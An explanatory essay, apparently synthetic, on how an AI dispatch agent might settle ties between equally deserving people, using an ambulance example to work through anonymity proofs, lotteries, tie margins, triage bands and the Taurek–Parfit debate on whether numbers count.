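# How an AI agent should choose between people with equal claims

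## What a tie between people is, and why it needs a rule

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as answering calls, booking appointments or sending out vehicles. In some tasks, people need the same thing and there is only enough for one of them. Usually one person's need is more urgent, or one person stands to benefit more, and the agent can act on that difference. Occasionally it finds no difference that matters, and the people are tied. Philosophers have argued since at least the early 1980s about how a human official should settle ties, and hospitals have had to write rules for them. Whoever builds or oversees an agent has to decide beforehand how it should settle them, because an agent without a rule will still do something, even if it only serves whoever is first on a list.

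The basic term in the philosophical debate is the *claim*, which John Broome, whose theory of fairness set off much of that debate, used to mean a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. An ambulance crew's wish for a short drive is a reason to serve the nearer patient, but it isn't a claim because nobody owes it to the patient. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, treat the strength of a claim as strictly comparative, meaning how strong the reason for satisfying it is relative to the reasons for satisfying the others. In one of their cases, two partners have put one and three days a week into a project worth 20, and a fair trustee can give them 5 and 15. An ambulance can't be divided this way. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, says people turn to lotteries when nobody can sensibly divide the good and there are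 more claims than units of it.

Claims are *tied* when they compete and none outweighs the others on any relevant ground. A *tie-breaker* is a fact or a procedure that decides between tied claims. Two people always differ in something, such as their names, but most of these differences are not relevant because they make neither claim stronger.

### One ambulance and two callers

Suppose a dispatch agent has one ambulance left. Ana and Ben have both called, and each will die without it. The agent estimates that, allowing for the drive, Ana would have a 60% chance of surviving if it sent her the ambulance, and Ben would have a 58% chance if it sent him the ambulance. In a variant, Cara is with Ben, has the same estimated chance as he does, and would ride in the same ambulance, so the agent can send it either to Ana or to both Ben and Cara.

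Each caller has a claim. Whether the claims are tied depends on whether a gap of 0.02 makes Ana's the stronger one. If the gap is too small to count, the agent needs a tie-breaker, and four candidates come up again and again:

- Under an *equal-chance lottery*, the agent makes a draw that gives every option the same chance.
- Under the *first-noticed rule*, it helps the person whose need came to its attention first.
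- Under the *proximity rule*, it helps the person who is nearest or quickest to reach.
- Under the *greater-number rule*, it saves the larger group or, when survival is uncertain, takes the option with the highest expected number of survivors.

With two callers, the greater-number rule selects Ana, because helping her gives 0.60 expected survivors and helping the other caller gives 0.58. When Cara is added, the rule selects Cara and the other caller, with 1.16 expected survivors to Ana's 0.60, though philosophers dispute whether an extra person should decide the choice. The lottery gives Ana an even chance in both cases.

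### Why a rule that always names a winner cannot be anonymous

It seems safe to require that any tie-breaker satisfy *anonymity*, meaning that if people swap claims, only the names in the result change. If Ana wins on one set of facts, Ben must win when he has her facts and she has his. Serving whoever comes first in the alphabet violates this requirement because Ana wins either way. A rule that serves whoever called first meets it, because swapping the call times swaps the winner.

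Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves that no rule can meet this requirement in every case and still always produce a strict order. With two people, a strict order means naming a winner, and the proof needs only a file, F, in which Ana and Ben are exactly alike. Both estimates are 0.59, both calls arrive at the same instant from the same distance, and the names are only labels. T(F) is the person rule T selects.

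1. Suppose the rule selects Ana, so T(F) = Ana.
2. Exchange Ana and Ben throughout the file and call the result F′. By anonymity the winner changes places too, so T(F′) = Ben.
3. Every entry for Ana was the same as the matching entry for Ben, so the exchange altered nothing and F′ = F.
4. It follows that T(F) = Ben, which contradicts step 1. Starting from Ben leads to the same contradiction.

For larger groups, Feys works with complete rankings. Suppose some relabelling leaves the file unchanged but moves x into y's place. An anonymous ranking that puts x above y must then put y above the person whose place y moves into, and so on along the chain. The chain eventually returns to x, so x would have to rank above itself, which is impossible. For example, suppose that in a football league team a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all by one goal, and their other results match. Every pair has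 a clear winner, but the results give no basis for ranking the three. A rule that only has to name one winner can sometimes work where a complete ranking can't, because two interchangeable people may both stand below a third. With only Ana and Ben, there is no third person to name.

Real callers nearly always differ in something, if only by a few milliseconds, but one symmetric file among those the rule must be able to handle is enough to make anonymity impossible. Feys points out that a blank record is enough. A dispatch system has one when it has logged two calls and no details. The proof doesn't apply to asymmetric files. With estimates of 0.60 and 0.58, "serve the higher estimate" is both anonymous and decisive, and so is "serve the lower estimate". Anonymity therefore rules out favouring people by name but does very little to narrow the choice among the four rules.

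Feys also lists the ways a rule can handle ties: it can leave some unbroken, let identity count, use chance, or bring in data from outside the file. Chess organisers combine several of these. They compare tied players on a series of secondary scores, and if the players are still tied, they toss a coin or go by alphabetical order. For the ambulance, leaving the tie unbroken means both callers die, and letting identity count means Ana is chosen over Ben every time their claims are equal. The remaining options are chance and outside data, but the callers could tie on the outside data too unless it is sure to differ between them.

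### What the file settles and what it leaves open

Two further theorems separate what the file determines from what somebody has to add. The first allows a rule to leave people tied, so its output divides the callers into groups. Feys requires the rule to put two people in the same group if some relabelling can swap them without changing the file, and in different groups otherwise. Exactly one division meets both requirements. Feys calls it the *orbit partition*, and the people within each group are interchangeable as far as the file goes. The proof is short because the two requirements nearly define the division already. The theorem is useful mainly because it gives designers something definite to compute before they break a tie.

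In the symmetric file, Ana and Ben form one group. In the original file, with 0.60 and 0.58, they are in separate groups, even if the designers think the gap is too small to matter. In the variant, Ben and Cara form one group, provided their entries match. Ana is in a group by herself, because swapping her with Ben would put her next to Cara and so change the file.

The remaining theorem concerns rules that produce a full ranking and keep the members of each group next to one another. Feys proves that every such rule consists of the orbit partition plus a *completion*, which is an order among the groups whose claims are tied and an order inside each group. Every completion also yields such a rule. For Ana, Ben and Cara, there are two ways to order the groups and two ways to order Ben and Cara, so there are four possible rankings. Only the order of the groups affects who gets the ambulance,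 because Ben and Cara travel together.

Feys calls the whole completion arbitrary, but the word covers two situations. No fact in the file could be used to choose between Ben and Cara. The choice between Ana and the pair could be based on the pair having two members or on Ana having the higher individual estimate, but the file gives no reason to count one of these facts and ignore the other. A designer who ranks the pair first because it is larger has taken a moral position, which the mathematics neither supports nor undermines.

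A random draw avoids the impossibility because it yields a pair of chances, p for Ana and 1 − p for Ben, instead of a name. On the symmetric file, exchanging the names must leave that pair unchanged, so p = 1 − p and p = 1/2. Equal chances are the only anonymous answer, so a coin weighted 60 to 40 towards Ana fails. Once the coin has landed, though, only one of two people with identical entries has the ambulance, and exchanging their names would change who gets help. Feys says that a uniform draw restores anonymity "in the marginal sense", meaning in the probability that one person ends up above another. Feys expects a version of the completion theorem to hold for random rules but has not proved one.

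### Picking, choosing and what the loser can be told

If a coin lands heads, the ambulance goes to Ana, but the coin gives nobody a reason to prefer her. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this *picking*. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein summarises their work as saying that people *choose* when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and *pick* when they are indifferent and take something anyway. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a guest offered one candy from a bowl of identical ones, in a yearbook of the Berlin Wissenschaftskolleg. She added that there was something unfair about calling picking the realm of small decisions.

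The ambulance case supports her view. Nothing favours Ana over Ben, so the last step is a pick. Unlike candies, though, the two callers have claims, and each claim is a weighty reason that the other offsets. People can still have reasons for making the pick in a particular way. Spiekermann notes that an arbitrary decision by the person in charge may always reflect some hidden partiality, whereas a properly run draw is unpredictable and keeps such motives out. This is much of the case for having a rule. Designers can choose a procedure for reasons and defend it to others, even though they have no reason to favour the particular person it selects.

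Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, think that picking falls short of what a full agent can do. They take from the philosopher Ruth Chang the idea of a *voluntarist reason*, which a person creates by committing to some consideration when the given reasons don't settle the choice. In Chang's example, someone torn between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist makes a secret love of sequins count in favour of the trapeze. Swanepoel and Corks argue that machines break ties differently, and describe image classifiers that pool the votes of several neural networks. When the votes split evenly between "dog" and "cat", the system may go by how common each animal was in the training data, the networks' average confidence, the lowest index number or a random number. Using the lowest index number gives the same answer whenever the same tie recurs, while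 using a random number may change it. Swanepoel and Corks conclude that the system lacks one hallmark of agency because it doesn't create its own reason in any of these cases.

That conclusion is broader than its examples support. A language model asked to choose between Ana and Ben can write out a consideration in favour of either, or it may pick the name listed first, a tendency known as position bias. Facts about classifiers cannot settle whether the written consideration amounts to willing a reason. Chang's theory also may not fit exact ties. Swanepoel and Corks describe the reasons on each side as equal, but Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), holds that the alternatives in a typical hard choice are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and neither is better, yet they are not equally good. Wang (2025) raises a separate doubt in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, arguing that agents built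 to optimise several objectives at once cannot even identify when options are incommensurable.

Even if machines cannot will reasons, it is hard to see what Ben loses by it. In an example from Swanepoel and Corks, two applicants suit a job equally well, and a human manager makes one applicant's membership of a debate club the deciding reason. They grant that this may look arbitrary to an observer, but they count it as a full exercise of agency. That is a poor answer to the rejected applicant. Unlike the would-be trapeze artist, who is choosing for herself, the manager is making a choice about someone else's life, and the applicant cannot tell whether the debate club was the real reason or a cover for a preference the manager would rather not admit. Swanepoel and Corks rule out a random pick here because the stakes are high. Yet the stakes are higher in one of Spiekermann's examples, where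 two equally deserving people need the only available kidney and the sensible thing to do is toss a coin.

On Spiekermann's view, the allocator owes the loser fair chances and a true statement that the loser could easily have won. Neither condition requires the allocator to invent a reason. A fresh coin toss meets both, because a slight change in the throw would have sent the ambulance to Ben. Alphabetical order meets neither, and the same is true of choosing by debate club, because the rejected applicant would have needed a different past to win on that ground, and even then the manager might have chosen a different ground.

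## Deciding whether the claims are really tied

Before a dispatch agent draws lots between Ana and Ben, it has to establish that their claims are tied. Its designers must decide which facts count and how large a difference in those facts breaks a tie. If they choose carelessly, the agent may hardly ever draw lots. If any fact can count, the agent will nearly always find one that favours somebody, and if any difference can break a tie, two survival estimates calculated to three decimal places will hardly ever match.

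### Which facts can break a tie

The philosopher Frances Kamm devised a case to test which facts may count. A rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm and others judge that the rescuer should toss a coin, even though the second option does slightly more good. In the ambulance example, suppose Ana's and Ben's estimates are equal, but the crew could also treat a neighbour's sore throat at Ben's address. An agent that simply adds up benefits would save Ben rather than Ana because of the sore throat.

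Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, explain the judgement by arguing that when two people's claims are tied, fairness entitles each of them to a 50% chance of rescue. Letting the sore throat decide takes that chance away from one of them. On their test, a further claim may break a tie only if some number of claims like it could together balance one person's claim to that 50% chance. No number of sore throats could balance a 50% chance of living, so the choice should still be made by coin toss.

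The further claim doesn't have to be as serious as death, however. Kamm thinks that preventing paralysis in one leg could decide between two deaths, although no number of such paralyses would justify letting someone die. To make room for cases like this, Bourguignon and Mossé distinguish establishing a tie, which means balancing a rival claim, from breaking a tie that already exists. They sort the existing views into three:

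- *Free for All*: any claim can break any tie, so the sore throat decides.
- *Establishing-Breaking Symmetry*: a claim can break a tie only if claims of its kind could also establish one with the tied claims. Full-body paralysis can do both against death, while a sore throat and a paralysed leg can do neither.
- *Establishing-Breaking Asymmetry*: some claims can break ties that they could not establish. The paralysed leg can decide between two deaths, and the sore throat still can't.

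They defend the asymmetric view, and their test explains why it has a middle category. Preventing a paralysed leg cannot balance saving a life, but it may balance a 50% chance of saving one.

Designers can apply the test in advance to every entry in a caller's record. The crew's wish for a shorter drive fails because it isn't a claim. Cara's claim to her life passes easily, though people dispute whether the choice should depend on the number of lives at stake. The test helps less with a broken wrist or a lost finger, because someone must first judge how bad an injury must be to weigh against an even chance of living. Bourguignon and Mossé offer the test to explain the coin-tossing judgement, not to argue for it, so a person who gives no weight to fair chances can accept the explanation and still choose on the basis of the sore throat.

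Many small considerations together can also decide a case. Suppose one option saves a person from death and the other spares 1,001 people a mild illness. Most participants in this debate would prevent the death. Now suppose each option also spares ten people a severe illness. Some theorists think the second option then becomes the better choice, because its ten severe illnesses offset the death and its 1,001 mild illnesses outweigh the first option's ten severe ones. Bourguignon and Mossé assume that one death balances ten severe illnesses, which in turn balance 1,000 mild ones. The decision then rests on one extra mild illness, which is no better a tie-breaker than a sore throat. A scoring system that adds up every benefit will make this kind of decision unless its designers prevent minor benefits from deciding the outcome.

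The problem is harder when very many people are tied. With N people tied, each has a fair chance of 1/N, and the test compares the further claim with that smaller chance. Bourguignon and Mossé imagine a rescuer who can save only one of N people, where N exceeds the number of people who have ever bought a lottery ticket. If a claim to a chance weakens as the chance shrinks, a sore throat is eventually enough to decide who lives. They call the view that such claims weaken the *Discounting Fairness View* and think it may be plausible, but expect some readers to find the result counterintuitive. Alternatively, a fair chance keeps significant weight however small it is. Letting the sore throat decide is then a greater wrong in the enormous case than in the original one, because it takes a weighty chance from N people.

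Whether someone accepts discounting may depend on how they think about risk in general. Discounting suits people who judge a policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. People who judge it by what actually happens to each person have more reason to object, because whoever would have won the draw loses a whole life. Bourguignon and Mossé leave the matter open. Designers who use the two-person test to make a single list of admissible facts, then apply it to ties of every size, have in effect rejected discounting.

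### What a gap of 0.02 is worth

Survival chances clearly count, so the remaining issue is size. Suppose that Ana's estimate of 0.60 and Ben's of 0.58 each have a standard error of 0.04, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true chance. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.04² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.057.

The gap is therefore about 0.35 standard errors. With normally distributed errors and no other information about the callers, the probability that Ana's true chance is higher is about 0.64. Errors that affect both estimates alike partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.04 and the probability rises to 0.69. Designers therefore need to know how accurately the model compares two callers, which they can't work out from the separate standard errors alone.

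If the agent always serves Ana, it expects to save 0.60 lives per decision. If it tosses a coin, it expects to save 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.59, or on average one fewer life per 100 such ties. The choice makes a much larger difference to each caller. Compared with the coin, always serving Ana raises her chance of survival from 0.30 to 0.60 and lowers Ben's from 0.29 to zero. Someone who counts only lives saved sees a gain of 0.01, while someone who thinks Ben has a claim to a fair chance sees him lose 0.29 to achieve that gain.

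Tossing a coin loses, on average, half the gap between the two estimates of claim strength, whatever the standard error. A *tie margin* is the largest gap that a rule still treats as a tie. A margin of m limits the expected loss to m/2 per decision, so designers who will accept losing at most one life in 50 ties should set it at 0.04. Statistical significance is a poor basis for setting the margin. At the usual 5% level, the gap would have to reach about 0.11 to be significant, and a coin toss just inside that margin would lose 0.055 expected lives, or one life in about 18 ties. A less accurate model would widen this margin and so allow larger losses.

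The calculation requires the estimates to be the best available guesses. When callers of a certain kind differ little, an unusually high estimate is partly luck, and a good model moves it towards the average. If true survival chances vary among such callers with a standard deviation of 0.04, the same as the standard error, this correction halves the gap to 0.01. Tossing a coin then lowers the expected chance of survival by 0.005.

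With more than two callers, the agent also has to choose which estimate to measure gaps from. Suppose the margin is 0.04 and a third caller's estimate is 0.55. Ana is tied with Ben, and Ben is tied with the third caller, but Ana is 0.05 ahead of the third caller, so those two are not tied. One solution is to measure every gap from the highest estimate, which would include Ana and Ben in the draw and leave out the third caller.

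### Bands, exact scores and intervals

Hospital triage protocols often convert a medical score into a few priority groups and treat everyone in a group alike. Physicians at a large urban teaching hospital checked how well this separates patients, using 120 people with COVID-19 who had needed intensive care and a ventilator between 20 March and 4 May 2020. These were the first 50 known to have died and 70 chosen at random from those who had gone home or were still in hospital. Fifteen of the 70 died later, making 65 deaths in all. The physicians calculated each patient's organ-failure score at the time of triage. Four of them also judged, from a written summary, how long each patient would probably live after surviving the illness. The physicians then sorted the patients by the rules of four US states.

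New York's rule, which used only the organ-failure score, gave top priority to 90.8% of the patients, including 84.6% of those who died. Maryland's and Pennsylvania's rules gave it to 85%, and an earlier Massachusetts rule with a narrower top group gave it to 66.7%. At these rates, two patients picked at random from the 120 would have tied at least 82% of the time in New York and about 55% of the time in Massachusetts. The shares may differ at other hospitals because the physicians deliberately included many patients who died. They also counted a short life expectancy against a patient only when the judgements showed strong agreement and confidence, and looser standards would have produced fewer ties.

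The patients in a band were not necessarily alike. Of the 104 with an organ-failure score of 6 or less, 51 died, but their scores at triage had done little to predict those deaths. Ranking patients by exact score would have broken more ties without making the decisions much better. A wide band is reasonable when the score predicts so little, but any band treats people near its edges inconsistently. If survival bands are 0.05 wide and start at multiples of 0.05, Ana at 0.60 is in a higher band than Ben at 0.58, while callers at 0.60 and 0.64 are tied despite a gap twice as large. Ranking by exact score avoids this inconsistency, but then a lead of any size settles the choice, even one as doubtful as Ana's.

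Intervals account directly for the uncertainty of the scores. Boyle (1998), in *Organizations selecting people*, argued that selectors should treat candidates as equals to the extent that a test cannot reliably tell them apart. His example was the eleven-plus, an intelligence test that British authorities used to allocate grammar-school places. He put wrong allocations at 1% from marking errors, 10% from variation in performance and 15% from failed predictions, and added them to get 26%. With places for a quarter of the children, he would have admitted the top 5%, rejected the bottom 55% and held a lottery for the remaining 40%, with better chances for higher scores. Boyle admits that adding the figures relies on debatable assumptions. The example also shows that the candidates a test cannot reliably tell apart can make up a large part of the field.

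The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public funder of research, has kept its lotteries much smaller. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out a Bayesian method for deciding which proposals should enter one:

1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6. A statistical model separates the quality of the proposal from the strictness of the person scoring it and from random error.
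2. The model computes each proposal's *expected rank*, which is 1 plus the sum, over all its rivals, of the probability that the rival is at least as good.
3. The funder puts the proposals in order of expected rank and draws a provisional funding line at the last one it can afford.
4. The model gives each rank a 50% credible interval, a range that has a 50% probability of containing the true rank. Proposals whose intervals include the funding line go into a lottery for the remaining grants, and the funder accepts or rejects the others outright.

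Heyard and colleagues tried this on fellowship applications from February 2020. Three of the five panels needed no lottery. The medical panel and the science and engineering panel each had two fellowships left for four proposals. Matthias Egger, president of the SNSF's research council, says in the foundation's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* that only 9 of 278 proposals were affected when it first drew lots in project funding, in March 2021. Such numbers depend heavily on the width of the interval. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% level a "political choice", made to keep the lottery groups small.

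In the ambulance case, their method gives Ana an expected rank of 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 and Ben an expected rank of 1.64. If the intervals leave out equal probabilities at each end, both callers' 50% intervals cover first and second place, so the agent draws lots. It stops drawing lots when the probability that Ana has the better chance reaches 0.75, at a gap of about 0.038. With 95% intervals, it would keep drawing lots up to a gap of about 0.11. Choosing a credible level therefore indirectly sets a tie margin, and designers should work out what that margin is.

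Any hard margin also lets a small change in a score cause a large change in someone's chances. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested the Swiss selection rule on review scores from two machine-learning conferences. Changing one review by one point could alter a paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3. Under the ambulance rule, a change of 0.001 in Ana's estimate near the margin can take Ben from an even chance to none. Goldberg and colleagues propose letting chances rise in a straight line with the score until they reach certainty. If designers want certainty at a gap of 0.10, Ana's chance for a smaller gap d is 0.5 + 5d. At a gap of 0.02, she has a 60% chance and Ben has 40%.

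The table applies each method to the two callers, with the standard errors and bands used above.

| Method | Ana's chance of the ambulance at a gap of 0.02 | Gap at which the draw stops | Largest expected loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 100% | any gap above 0 | 0 |
| Bands 0.05 wide | 100%, because a band edge separates the callers | at most 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 50% intervals | 50% | 0.038 | 0.019 |
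| 95% intervals | 50% | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| Chances rising in a straight line | 60% | 0.10 | 0.0125 |

The straight-line method loses fewer lives than a coin toss with the same cut-off, because it rarely picks the weaker claim when the gap is wide. But it gives people unequal chances, so designers who adopt it need a reason to think that is fair.

### Is uncertainty a reason to draw lots?

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that many decisions based on predictions should involve chance. In one of their cases, two patients need the same kidney and have survival probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. They follow Broome's view that a slightly weaker claim still deserves some chance, so they think it unfair to give the second patient no chance of getting the kidney. They add that an equally accurate model might reverse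 the order, and that predictions are especially unstable for people who resemble few others in the training data. An agent that always follows its predictions can also repeat its mistakes on the same people. For example, if several employers buy screening software from one vendor, one mistaken score may lead all of them to reject the same applicant.

A fixed prediction model makes the same error whenever it receives the same entries. If the dispatch model underrates callers like Ben by 0.02, they will lose every close case. For such a model, an objection to lotteries that the economist Francis Edgeworth made in 1888 therefore has little force. As Boyle recounts, Edgeworth considered drawing lots for borderline candidates at Cambridge and called it superfluous because examinations were already "a sort of lottery". Two years later he was more favourable to the idea.

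Jain and colleagues also measured how much a lottery would reduce accuracy. They used Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people and simulated giving assistance to the quarter most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. People received assistance automatically if all 11 versions placed them in the top quarter. If only some versions did, they entered a lottery weighted by the number of versions that placed them there. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, and the share of places going to people who did stay out of work for a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. With single decision trees, the lottery allocated 74% of the places, and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

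They accept the philosopher Brad Hooker's objection that a lottery can be gravely unfair when claims differ greatly, as when one patient has a 0.99 chance of survival and the other 0.01. They therefore favour *partial lotteries*, which leave the strongest and weakest claims out of the draw. They don't recommend lotteries for criminal trials, because defendants do not compete with one another for acquittal.

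*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) gives the best reply. It proves that if a decision-maker has a complete probability model, some non-random choice has at least as high an expected utility as any lottery. A lottery's expected utility is an average over the options it might select, and an average cannot exceed the best of them. The paper directs this proof at the Swiss method, which builds a full probability model and then randomises anyway. The proof also applies to Ana and Ben. The estimates of 0.60 and 0.58 already account for the doubt about each caller, so if both became less certain but kept the same values, tossing a coin would still lower expected utility by 0.01.

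Jain and colleagues suggest that the utility lost by using a lottery may be illusory, because the predictions are so uncertain. They are right about raw estimates that exaggerate the differences between people. But once a good model has corrected for that exaggeration, the true difference is as likely to be larger than the estimate as smaller, so uncertainty alone is no longer a reason to dismiss the loss.

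Fairness can still justify a coin toss, because the proof measures only how good the selection is and leaves out anything Ben loses by having no chance. Distrust of the probabilities can also justify it, and Goldberg and colleagues themselves recommend randomising when a decision-maker has only overlapping ranges. Suppose the agent knows that Ana's chance lies between 0.52 and 0.68 and Ben's between 0.50 and 0.66, but has no basis for saying where. If it always serves Ana, it will choose wrongly whenever Ben's chance is higher. A coin toss has a 50% chance of choosing correctly in either case, and no other rule can guarantee more. This argument is weak for a dispatch model whose estimates have matched the results of thousands of past calls, but much stronger for a language model that has produced the figure "60%" in reply to a prompt and has no such record.

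## Whether the greater number should decide

Tossing a coin between Ana and Ben lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.01 compared with always serving Ana. Once Cara is waiting with Ben, a coin toss between the two addresses gives 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.88 expected survivors, 0.28 fewer than sending the ambulance to the pair. Anyone who would still toss the coin needs a reason that justifies losing, on average, more than one life in every four such decisions.

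### Counting people and adding up chances

Under the greater-number rule, a rescuer counts people when rescue is certain and adds up their chances of survival when it isn't. The expected number saved under option o is

E(o) = p₁(o) + p₂(o) + … + pₙ(o),

where n is the number of people who need help and pᵢ(o) is the chance that person i survives if the rescuer takes option o. None of the three callers can survive without the ambulance, so E is 0.60 + 0 + 0 = 0.60 for Ana's address and 0 + 0.58 + 0.58 = 1.16 for the other.

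The sum is correct even if the callers' fates are linked. Ben and Cara would share an ambulance, so one traffic jam could kill them both. If they always lived or died together, there would be a 58% chance of two survivors and a 42% chance of none, which still averages 1.16 survivors. Linking their fates does lower the chance that at least one survives, from about 82% if their fates are independent to 58% if they are fully linked, but the rule doesn't use that chance.

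The formula cannot rank options with equal totals. If Ana and Ben are the only callers and each has a chance of 0.59, both options score 0.59, and the agent needs another way to choose.

Counting people and adding up chances can also give different answers. If Ana's chance were 0.90 and Ben and Cara had 0.40 each, the pair would be the larger group, but Ana's address would have the higher expected number, 0.90 against 0.80. If Ana had 0.60 and the others 0.31 each, the pair's total would be higher by 0.02, although each of them would gain only about half as much as Ana. Most of the philosophical debate is about people who all have the same amount to lose or gain. It applies directly to Ana, Ben and Cara only if the gap between 0.60 and 0.58 falls within the tie margin, and the arguments below assume that it does.

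### Taurek's case against counting

The philosopher John Taurek made the best-known attack on the rule in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines that he owns a supply of a drug and that six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Many people think the owner obviously ought to save the five, special obligations aside. Taurek gives several arguments that the owner may save either David or the five.

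Suppose the drug's owner knows and likes David and has never met the others. Taurek thinks it would not be wrong to give David the drug, and he expects many readers to agree. But if the number of strangers created a duty to save them, liking David could not cancel it. An army doctor with a duty to treat five soldiers still has that duty even if he would prefer to treat a foreign acquaintance. Taurek concludes that numbers alone create no such duty.

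Now suppose the drug belongs to David. He may keep it without wronging any of the five. If David may do this, Taurek sees no reason why another owner, with no special obligations to anyone, may not give him the drug.

People who would save the five usually say that five deaths are a worse outcome than one. Taurek has David reply, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for each of the five if they die, and worse for David if he does. Each person who dies loses one life, however many others die too. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they are worth more to him. But he says that a person's loss matters to him because of what it means to that person, and nobody suffers the combined loss.

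If he had no special concern for any of the six, Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of them a 50% chance. He would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, shows that many philosophers misread Taurek when they take this to mean that the rescuer must toss a coin. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, for instance, describes Taurek as arguing that we "should follow a principle that directs us to flip a fair coin". Taurek asks what one should do when one has no special concern for anybody, but he answers by saying what he would do. He also allows the drug's owner to give it to David because he likes him, which would violate a duty to toss a coin because it leaves the five with no chance. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, reads Taurek the same way and adds that, for him, tossing a coin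 best expresses equal concern but is not morally better than saving one of the groups without a toss.

Taurek's arguments about the drug imply that a dispatcher has no duty to send the ambulance to Ben and Cara merely because there are two of them. They do not imply that sending it there is wrong. He does, however, object to presenting a policy of always saving the larger group as equal concern for everybody, and he compares such a policy to giving priority to people with high IQs.

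### Parfit's reply

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) answers that David's permission to keep the drug belongs to David alone. Most people think that someone may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life. They also think that a bystander who could save either the arm or the life, without giving anything up, ought to save the life. Both beliefs can be true if the permission depends on whose arm it is. Taurek has to reject the belief about the bystander, and he does, saying that a bystander may save the arm. Parfit can think of nobody else who holds this view and also thinks that people may put themselves first.

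Parfit treats friendship similarly. Losing someone we love would be so terrible that a duty to strangers may not require it. But if David is only a slight acquaintance, Parfit thinks most people would give up the permission to favour him before the duty to save five lives. Neither kind of permission is much use to a dispatch agent, which has no life of its own at stake and is not supposed to favour any caller.

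Parfit's argument for adding up losses starts from a single life. A person can sensibly judge that fifty mild headaches would be worse to go through than one migraine, because they involve more suffering in total. If fifty people each have one such headache, the total suffering is about the same. Nobody feels that total, but a person who has fifty headaches over several years never feels the total at any one moment either. Parfit also thinks David can prefer his own survival without moral failing, even if it is the worse outcome, because the better outcome would demand too much of him.

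Parfit sees some value in tossing a coin. When a rescuer can save only one of two people, a toss gives both a chance without reducing the number saved. There is still a case for a toss between David and the five, but Parfit believes the loss of life outweighs it. He then argues that equality, to which Taurek appeals, supports saving the greater number: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

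These replies work well against the claim that sums of suffering make no sense, but they do less to show that a rescuer has to act on such sums. Taurek could accept that two deaths contain more loss than one and still ask why Ana should die because of a total that no single person suffers. To persuade him, a defender of the greater number needs an argument that doesn't appeal to the total.

### Whether one more person can break a tie

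The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon offered such an argument, known as the *balancing argument*. It compares people one at a time, and for the ambulance it goes as follows:

1. Compare Ana's claim with Ben's. The two balance, so if they were the only callers, the agent could go to either address.
2. Now consider Cara. Ben's claim has already balanced Ana's, so nothing is left on Ana's side to set against Cara's.
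3. Cara's claim therefore breaks the tie, and the agent should send the ambulance to her address.
4. Once the crew is there, it can take Ben as well at no further cost, so it must.

Kamm supports the second and third steps with a point about equal treatment. If the agent would toss the same coin whether or not Cara was there, her need to be saved has made no difference to the decision, so on Kamm's view the agent has not counted her.

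Otsuka objected that the argument combines claims after all. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, sets out the objection and finds it convincing. If the agent really compares Ana with one person at a time, it finds a tie with Ben and another with Cara, and has nothing to break either tie. Cara's claim tips the balance only because Ben's claim is still offsetting Ana's. According to Henning, Kamm later agreed that the argument is open to this objection.

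The objection shows only that people who refuse to combine claims cannot use the balancing argument to justify saving the pair. Saving the pair may still be right, and Otsuka does not recommend refusing to combine claims. *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* describes four people whose limbs are all paralysed and a rescuer with three pills. Three of the patients would each regain both arms from a single pill. The fourth would regain one limb per pill, up to three limbs. A rescuer who compares individual claims will always prefer to take a pill from the fourth patient and give it to one of the others, because restoring two limbs is a greater benefit than restoring one. Repeating this step leads from giving the fourth patient all the pills to giving the other three one each. But when the rescuer compares those two distributions directly, the fourth patient stands to regain three limbs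 and nobody else more than two, so the strongest individual claim favours going back to the start, which means that for every distribution there is another the rescuer prefers.

A sceptic can avoid the circle by denying that the larger individual benefit should win, as Taurek does when he says a bystander may save an arm rather than a life. Few people would agree with him. *Don't Count on Taurek* rejects Otsuka's argument but replaces it with a similar one, also meant to show that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices.

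Muñoz examines Kamm's point about equal treatment by comparing rescues to elections in which people vote for their own survival. Saving the greater number corresponds to majority rule, and Taurek's view to unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if every voter prefers it, so any disagreement leaves a tie. Both rules satisfy anonymity, because swapping the voters' names never changes which option wins. They differ in *responsiveness*. Under a responsive rule, if two options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins.

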